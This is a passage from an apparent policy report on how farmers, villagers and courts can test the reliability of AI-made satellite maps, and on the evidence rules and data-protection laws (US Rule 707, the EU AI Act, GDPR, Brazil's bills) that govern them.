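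The agency should also provide the map's accuracy for similar places. For a small coffee plot under shade trees, this means precision and recall for small shaded plots in that region, not overall accuracy for the country. If the agency has no such figures, someone has to collect an independent sample. If surveyors visit 100 randomly chosen flagged plots and find that 80 are real clearings, the map's precision there is probably between about 72% and 88%. At the pace of IBAMA's inspectors, who manage two embargoes a day in the field, the visits would take one person 50 working days. Collecting complaints from members, as Brazil's farm confederation has done, is much easier but cannot produce an error rate.

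Field photographs are the cheapest evidence to collect, since many phones can record the location and time. They show what is on the land now, so proving what was there in 2019 or 2005 requires a photograph of something old, such as thick coffee stems or a worn house foundation, and someone qualified may have to estimate its age.

A challenger may also need an image analyst. The Human Rights Watch analyst who answered Russian television's claims about a bombed Syrian school spent a week on a single building, and few families can pay for that much specialist work.

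A commercial image is a minor expense for a farmer with a loan of 490,800 reais. In Madhya Pradesh, however, the smallest image order would cost a farmer more than three times the average crop insurance payment of about 13,900 rupees for the 2025 monsoon season. Indian insurers, by contrast, already run their own yield models.

Farmers and villagers with the same problem can share the cost of a challenge. A cooperative could hire one analyst to show that a map mistakes old coffee for forest, then use the analyst's report for all its members. The agency should then recheck similar plots without waiting for each owner to complain, because a model or a set of instructions that caused one error has probably caused others like it.

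### Maps made by the people who live there

Residents can also challenge a map by making their own. The villagers in Gujarat's Narmada district who walked their plots with GPS devices could record boundaries and uses that satellite images don't show. Such a map is strongest as evidence of where a plot ends, who works it and how long they have worked it.

Residents who make their own map have an interest in the result, as farmers do when they draw their own boundaries in the CAR. Small errors in walking a boundary can also make a large difference to the measured area. Someone who walked 5 metres outside the edge of a 45 by 45 metre plot all the way round would overstate its area by almost 50%. The map is much more convincing as evidence if the residents keep the GPS tracks, record who walked and when, and get neighbours to confirm the boundary. An outsider could then re-walk a random sample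 of plots.

In *Awas Tingni v. Nicaragua* (2001), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled for an indigenous community whose forest the government had treated as state land and opened to a logging company. The community was not disputing a satellite map, but its evidence included a map of its territory, along with testimony about how people used the forest. The court recognised the community's right to the land but did not adopt the outline on the community's map. It ordered Nicaragua to mark out the boundary with the community's participation, and the government did not hand over the title until December 2008.

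A community map can prove that people have used an area, even if it doesn't establish exactly where the area ends. The map can also expose those people to removal, as the claims from Khedasan did, so residents should agree on who may see it before they submit it.

### Two versions of one model

Researchers at the University of Strathclyde have proposed a way for courts to judge how reliable a machine's classification is. It is based on "hot-tubbing", a legal practice in which two expert witnesses jointly set out where they agree and disagree. According to ESA, the team runs one model in two configurations, one set to avoid false positives and the other to avoid false negatives. A court would give most weight to classifications that are the same in both and look more closely at the rest.

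*Integrating AI in legal analysis of satellite imagery* describes a method that aims to reduce one kind of error a model makes. The model is a transformer, which has many components, called attention heads, that weigh how different parts of the input relate to each other. The method finds the most influential heads and adjusts their output. Other researchers first used this technique to make language models answer more truthfully. The paper tests it on disturbed forest in Sentinel-2 images, using a model originally developed for Central Europe. The abstract reports no error rates.

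ESA's article assigns the setting that avoids false positives to the prosecution and the one that avoids false negatives to the defence. Someone accused of illegal clearing would usually want the setting that avoids false positives, because it flags less clearing and so produces less evidence against them. The other setting could still help them if it showed that the clearing began before they bought the land.

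In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 plots have been cleared. The strict setting finds 70 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other 900. The lenient setting finds 95 and wrongly flags 15% of the other 900. It also flags every plot that the strict setting flags.

| | Cleared | Not cleared | Share cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both settings flag the plot | 70 | 9 | 89% |
| Only the lenient setting flags it | 25 | 126 | 17% |
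| Neither flags it | 5 | 765 | 0.6% |

The settings agree on 849 plots, and are wrong about 14 of them. An expert can concentrate on the other 151, each of which a single map would have marked as either cleared or not cleared. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) notes that accuracy scores often give false positives and false negatives equal weight, although their consequences can differ. Running both settings lets the judge see the choice of how to weigh the two kinds of error.

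However, agreement between the settings is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag only about one of the 900 uncleared plots, and 98% of the plots they both flagged would really have been cleared. In the example, both wrongly flag nine plots, and 89% of the plots they both flag were really cleared. The lenient setting flags every plot that the strict setting flags, so its agreement adds nothing to a strict flag. The pair works like one model that can answer yes, no or unsure. In practice the overlap may be less complete, because adjusting attention heads is not quite the same as moving a threshold, but both settings still share the same image and most of what the model learned in training.

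Both settings can therefore make the same mistake. Suppose that 30 of the uncleared plots are old orchards whose owners have just replanted them, and that the training labels treated every felled orchard as cleared forest. Both settings would probably flag all 30. They would then agree on about 109 plots, of which only 70 (64%) had really lost forest. An orchard owner would face matching results caused by the same labelling error.

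*Abductive Corroboration* quotes an evidence textbook on the rule in Scottish criminal law that crucial facts need support from "a second independent source". By that standard, two settings of one model should not count as two sources. A better second source would be a person who reads a sharper image without seeing the model's answer, a model trained on different labels, or a visit to the plot. The Strathclyde method could help decide which plots to visit, but the sample would also need to include some on which the settings agree, or the visits would miss cases like the orchards.

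### What a low appeal rate can show

Agencies often treat a lack of complaints as a sign that their decisions are right, as INPE does with Prodes. Few people appeal FEMA's disaster aid decisions either.

Two agencies can have the same appeal rate even if one makes 20 times as many mistakes. If each makes 10,000 decisions and receives 50 appeals, both have an appeal rate of 0.5%. But one may have made 50 mistakes, with everyone harmed appealing, while the other made 1,000, with only one in 20 of the people harmed appealing.

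A low appeal rate is reassuring only if people know about the decision, know that it was based on a map, can appeal cheaply and in time, and have a lot to lose if they don't. A household that GiveDirectly's map missed doesn't know there was a decision to appeal. A farmer who loses a loan has a lot to lose by not appealing, but may run out of time before the planting season.

The share of successful appeals is more useful, though it depends on what the reviewer can correct. Some of the requests that resulted in no change may have come from farmers with valid permits, who had a good case that INPE could not consider. INPE's note also does not explain what happened to roughly 194 of the 683 contested polygons, though redrawn outlines are a likely explanation. The share of successful appeals is also weak evidence about decisions that nobody contested.

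An agency has to check a random sample of uncontested decisions to learn how often they are wrong. If it rechecked 300 and found no mistakes, it could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. Reviewers would need to check permits and boundaries as well as the map, or they would miss the same kinds of mistake that INPE's channel misses.

A low appeal rate can also keep a review system from being overwhelmed. DATAGRO counts 5.4 million Prodes records on rural properties up to October 2025. If owners contested 1% of them, INPE would have 54,000 polygons to review, about 79 times the number contested by 2024. Many of those records predate the cut-off for loans, so the real number should be lower, but replying within the promised 60 days could still become hard. Complaints will probably rise once the credit check starts in January 2027, because many farmers will have a reason to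 look at the map for the first time. A rise would therefore be weak evidence that the map had got worse.

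## Rules for evidence made by machines

A farmer can ask a bank for the image it used to refuse a loan, but the law determines whether the bank must provide it. Rules of evidence govern what a court may consider, so they help only once there is a lawsuit. Rules on automated decisions apply earlier, when an agency or company decides, but they usually cover only certain uses of AI or decisions made without human involvement. Many of the people in the cases above would not be covered by either set of rules.

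### American courts and the missing expert

In US federal courts, expert testimony has to meet Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side that offers an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong.

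An analyst who testified about a machine-made damage map would have to meet this standard too. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) describes courts excluding experts who relied on software they could not explain. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, an expert could not explain how a commercial tool had scored the importance of patents. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York state case, an expert could not remember the prompt given to Microsoft Copilot, and the court got a different figure each time it tried the same prompt. A radar map made with open code and free images would do better on this point, because the other side could rerun the program.

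The rules have a gap when a party submits machine output without an expert. An insurance employee might print a map that marks a roof as undamaged and testify only to having printed it. In one prosecution, the government offered messages from the encrypted phone network Sky ECC with little more than a certificate that the files were copies of European police records. The police had used several programs, possibly including AI, to decrypt and sort the messages. The court refused to admit the messages without further proof of accuracy, but it relied on the rules about authenticity, which set a low standard and do not test reliability.

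The advisory committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version published in August 2025 applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Most of those who commented found the term too broad. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a revised draft limited to artificial intelligence:

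- The evidence must meet the same four requirements as expert testimony.
- The side offering it must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the judge can accept other proof.
- That side must give its opponent reasonable notice.
- The rule does not apply to facts that a court can accept without proof.

The draft's explanatory note would suit disputes about maps well. Judges would consider whether the training data represent the people or places in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. They would also consider whether the output can be reproduced, whether independent evaluators have had access, and whether the opponent has received the kind of information a human expert would disclose. The damage-mapping program whose score fell sharply on unfamiliar disasters would probably fail the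 validation test in a lawsuit over a new kind of disaster.

The note also refers to studies showing "a low rate of error". A low error rate could mislead a judge where damage is rare, as in the hypothetical city of 100,000 buildings. The judge would need to ask for the precision measured in a place where damage is about as common as in the disputed area.

### Explaining a model or testing it

Lawyers disagree about whether a court should admit the output of a model that nobody can fully explain. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, whose article appears in the committee's agenda book, would exclude such output because *Daubert* requires a judge to assess the method and not just the result. Their example is a program that learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures. Some damage models have a similar weakness, since the number of buildings in a scene can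 be enough for them to predict damage.

Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney argue that good independent tests can take the place of a full explanation. They borrow a comparison from two AI textbook writers, who ask whether a passenger would rather board an untried aircraft with a detailed safety explanation or one that has completed 100 flights. The committee's draft is a compromise in which a judge should usually exclude output that nobody can explain, but an expert can overcome this by showing how the system was trained and that it makes few errors.

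Testing seems a better basis for accepting a map as evidence than an explanation of how the model works, provided that the test covers similar places. Testing on untagged photos would have revealed that one image-recognition program was identifying horses by a copyright tag. Without a test on similar places, an explanation of the model would give little assurance to someone whose village has thatched roofs if the training images had none.

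### Objections to Rule 707, and its likely fate

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some commentators wanted to wait because they saw no problem yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

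Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) raises a more awkward objection, that the rule would probably encourage parties to bring to trial the unreliable evidence it was meant to control. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. Roth's answer is more persuasive, and the revised draft weakens the objection further by ordinarily requiring an expert.

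However, that expert might appear only before the judge, not the jury. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group representing companies and defence lawyers, raises the question of whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. The draft note suggests that judges warn jurors that machine output can be wrong. That warning may not be enough for a juror looking at a map with a red mark on the plaintiff's house.

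In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By early November, officials were moving slowly toward shelving the AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

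Rule 707 would have helped almost nobody in the cases above, even if it had been in force. It would bind US federal courts, but most US agencies do not have to follow the courts' rules of evidence when they decide a claim. Kim Schmadeke, whose trailer was damaged in a windstorm, appealed to FEMA itself. The rule would be more likely to help a homeowner who sues an insurer in federal court after a model has graded the roof from an aerial photograph. International judges, who have wide discretion over evidence, could also use the committee's checklist without adopting the rule.

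The US Constitution's guarantee of due process applies to some agency decisions that the evidence rules do not cover. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court weighed three things to decide what procedure a person is owed: what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and the burden on the government. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a claim that secret software scores denied them due process, because they had no way to check the scores. People who already receive a benefit have a stronger claim under the *Mathews* test than those applying for discretionary aid, so the test might not have helped disaster victims much.

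### Which maps the EU's AI Act covers

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to a list of "high-risk" uses, which includes public benefits, some law enforcement tools and AI that assists judges. Satellite maps are not a separate category, so the same map can be high-risk in one use and unregulated in another. The table applies the list to the cases above as if they had happened in the EU. Courts have not tested most of these interpretations.

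| Use of a machine-made map | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A public agency decides a household's housing aid | Probably | The list includes eligibility for essential public assistance |
| Rescue services choose which streets to search first | Probably | The list includes priorities for sending emergency crews |
| A charity chooses areas for cash payments | Probably not | The entry on benefits covers public authorities and those acting for them |
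| A bank blocks a farmer's loan over cleared land | Unclear | The list covers individuals' creditworthiness, but clearing land is not the same as being unable to repay |
| An insurer estimates a village's harvest | No | The insurance entry covers only life and health insurance |
| A buyer rejects a coffee plot | No | The list does not include choosing suppliers |
| A city plans services for a settlement | Probably not | The map does not decide any person's eligibility |
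| An environmental agency bars use of cleared land | Probably not | The law enforcement entries concern criminal offences |
| A party submits a damage map to a court | Probably not | The entry on courts covers tools that judges use to research or interpret facts and law |

The entry on evidence covers only tools that police or prosecutors use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. A model that finds clearings probably isn't covered, because it produces evidence rather than evaluating it. The Strathclyde researchers' two-setting method might be covered if a prosecutor used it to decide which classifications to trust.

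Some of the uses marked "probably" may also fall under an exception. A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it only performs a preparatory task and does not profile individuals. A map used to choose which houses inspectors visit might qualify. The exemption is sensible if inspectors do visit, but a map could formally keep it after staff stop making the visits.

The developer of a high-risk system must declare its accuracy, make it log its operation and design it so that people can oversee it. Organisations that use the system to make decisions about people must tell those people and keep the logs for at least six months. That may be too short for disputes about land, because a farmer might first hear of a map when applying for the next year's loan, and the logs could have been deleted by then.

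Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies only if the decision rests on a high-risk system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This could help a flood victim in Germany whose aid depended on a damage grade. It would not help a coffee grower in Ethiopia, because the buyer's screening tool isn't on the Act's list of high-risk systems and the Act covers affected people only if they are in the EU.

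An amendment postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so Article 86 will probably have little effect before then. Exporters must comply with the EU's deforestation rules almost a year earlier.

### Automated decisions about a person

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision, the person usually has a right to give their side and to ask for a human to intervene. The regulation covers data about a plot linked to a named farmer, but generally not data about a company's plot.

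Organisations often argue that a human made the final decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited that defence in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even when a different company produced the score.

In February 2025 the court went further in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result could be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

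This kind of explanation would suit an overlay test well. For the Amazon farm whose boundary was drawn 40 metres too far out, the ministry could explain that the overlap was 8 hectares, the limit was 6.25, and the farm would come off the list if its boundary lay 9 metres further in. The owner would see at once that the boundary was the problem, which a general description of Prodes would not reveal.

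Brazil's data protection law has a similar rule. Article 20 lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated processing, including decisions about their credit profile, and obliges the organisation to explain its criteria. A farmer blocked by the automatic list could try to use Article 20 once the loan check begins. The ministry might reply that the decision was not solely automated, because people drew the clearings and a bank made the decision. Even if the farmer won that argument, the review might also be automated, because a presidential veto in 2019 removed the requirement that a human carry it out.

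### Brazil's AI bills

Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Like the EU's AI Act, the Senate's text sorts systems by risk. It would let people affected by high-risk systems ask for an explanation, contest the result and request human review. The bill lists access to essential public services as a high-risk use, but an embargo does not clearly fit that category because it takes away the use of land rather than a service.

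The bill on AI in environmental protection is more specific. The Senate's science committee approved it on 4 November 2026 and sent it to the environment committee. According to Senado Notícias, the bill would create a national system of digital environmental evidence and would not let AI or drones replace land-clearing permits or environmental licences. A shared system could spare farmers some mistakes if it let IBAMA or a bank see state permits alongside satellite alerts.

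The bill's requirement for human supervision would matter most where a trained model already makes the map, as in INPE's new alerts for natural grassland and savanna. It would do little to correct wrong farm boundaries unless the supervisor also checked them.

None of these AI laws covers maps that people draw by eye. The removal notices sent to families in Gujarat were probably based on such maps, and the IBAMA embargoes also rest on human interpretation. India's rule that satellite images can only supplement other evidence on a forest claim does cover these maps, because it applies however someone made them, although officials did not always obey it.

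### Notice, records and error rates

The cheapest safeguard is to attach the image to the notice. MapBiomas already publishes before-and-after images for individual farms, so this is possible. Requiring each notice to show the family's own plot would make it harder to send the same notice to 142 families.

Keeping the original images, the boundary file and the version of the model costs little more. After UNITAC retrained Durban's building model, a resident who disputed an earlier outline could not have tested it by running the current version. Records should be kept for as long as the decision can still harm someone, so six months is not enough for an embargo that stays in force for years.

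Error rates by area and class take more work to estimate, though less than agencies might claim. Suppose an agency wants to estimate the precision of its clearing map for small and large clearings in each of Brazil's six biomes, with a margin of five percentage points either way. If precision is around 80%, the agency needs to check about 250 polygons in each of the 12 groups, or 3,000 in all. At ten minutes each, one interpreter with sharper images could check them in 500 hours, or about three months of work. A persimmon grower in the Atlantic Forest could then cite a figure for that region and size of clearing instead of a national average. To estimate recall, the agency would also need to sample land the map shows as uncleared.

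An outside body should do the audit, or at least draw the sample. The Federal University of Goiás has tested the Prodes map in this way, but an audit should also trace a random sample of decisions from the image to the final letter. Auditors should repeat the audit whenever the satellite or software changes.

None of this helps someone who has already sold a herd or lost a home. A hearing should therefore come before any step that is hard to reverse, but the rest of the order need not wait. In Altamira, IBAMA could have banned further clearing at once and given ranchers time to show their permits before they had to move their cattle. The forest was already gone, so a few more weeks of grazing would have done limited harm. A lost planting season is also hard to reverse, so banks need a deadline too.

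### Whether reviewers correct the machine

Lawmakers often rely on human review as the main safeguard, but people tend to defer to automated advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task, some with the help of a computer that announced important events. Students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. A reviewer who checks only the places marked on a damage map can miss unmarked damage in a similar way.

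Expertise gives people some protection against a machine's wrong suggestions, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right grade for about 80% of scans when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 46%. Grading a scan resembles grading a roof from the air. The drop in accuracy overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, since right ones presumably improved the radiologists' scores.

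People do better when they have information that the machine lacks. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied child welfare staff in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Staff did not know about the fault, but they could draw on the caller's account and the family's records. They were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong.

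The map cases fit this pattern. The *New York Times* reporters who rejected most of the craters their software flagged had looked at the image behind each one, and MapBiomas analysts check alerts against sharper images than some of the systems that issue the alerts use. Staff who reviewed disaster loans at the US Small Business Administration, by contrast, often had no photographs of the damage.

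The difference can be large. In the hypothetical city, the model flags 6,700 buildings, of which 4,900 are intact:

| Reviewer | Intact buildings still flagged | Destroyed buildings still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,900 | 1,800 | 27% |
| Defers to the model, removing 20% of the false flags | 3,920 | 1,800 | 31% |
| Checks sharper images, removing 80% of the false flags and 5% of the true ones | 980 | 1,710 | 64% |

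Both reviewers would satisfy a law that required only human supervision. Even after the careful reviewer has finished, more than a third of the remaining flags are wrong.

An agency can test whether its reviewers catch errors by adding known false flags to the queue. If reviewers approve 70 out of 100 planted errors, the agency should not tell a judge that a human has checked the map. It could also have them grade a sample of images before they see the machine's answer. The time spent on review matters too. Checking each of the 6,700 flags for two minutes would take about 223 hours, while checking each for five seconds would take about nine.

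### The case against heavy safeguards

Every safeguard takes time, and the delay may help an offender. A farmer who has just cleared forest illegally can plant pasture while asking for the model's settings, disputing an image's date and appealing. A rancher with lawyers will use these procedures better than a family with five hectares, so elaborate procedures can protect large offenders more than small farmers with a real grievance.

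Saving money is not a strong reason to issue embargoes remotely, at least in Brazil. IBAMA's figures imply that remote embargoes cover about 250,000 hectares a year in the Amazon. Issuing them remotely costs roughly 885,000 reais a year, compared with the 12.5 million or so it would cost in the field. The difference, a little over $2 million, is small for a federal government. The danger and delay of field inspections are better reasons for working remotely, but neither justifies omitting the image from the notice or skipping the permit search.

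Delay does the most harm when a map is used to distribute aid. GiveDirectly began paying families in Jamaica 14 days after Hurricane Melissa. If it had been required to hold hearings first for everyone outside the chosen areas, people whose homes had collapsed would have waited longer for money. It would be better to pay quickly and reserve part of the budget for missed households, who could apply afterwards with a photograph.

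Strict rules for AI could also push agencies towards methods that the rules do not cover. If officials need an audit to use a model but not to trace outlines by hand, they may choose to trace by hand, even if it is slower and no more accurate. This is another reason to base safeguards on the consequences of a decision rather than the software used.

Deadlines need care for the same reason. If every embargo lapsed when IBAMA failed to answer an objection within 60 days, offenders could file so many baseless objections that the agency couldn't answer them in time. A narrower rule would lift the embargo only if the farmer supplied a permit number and the agency failed to check it by the deadline. Looking up a permit takes far less work than judging an orchard's history, and supplying a false number would be easy to punish.
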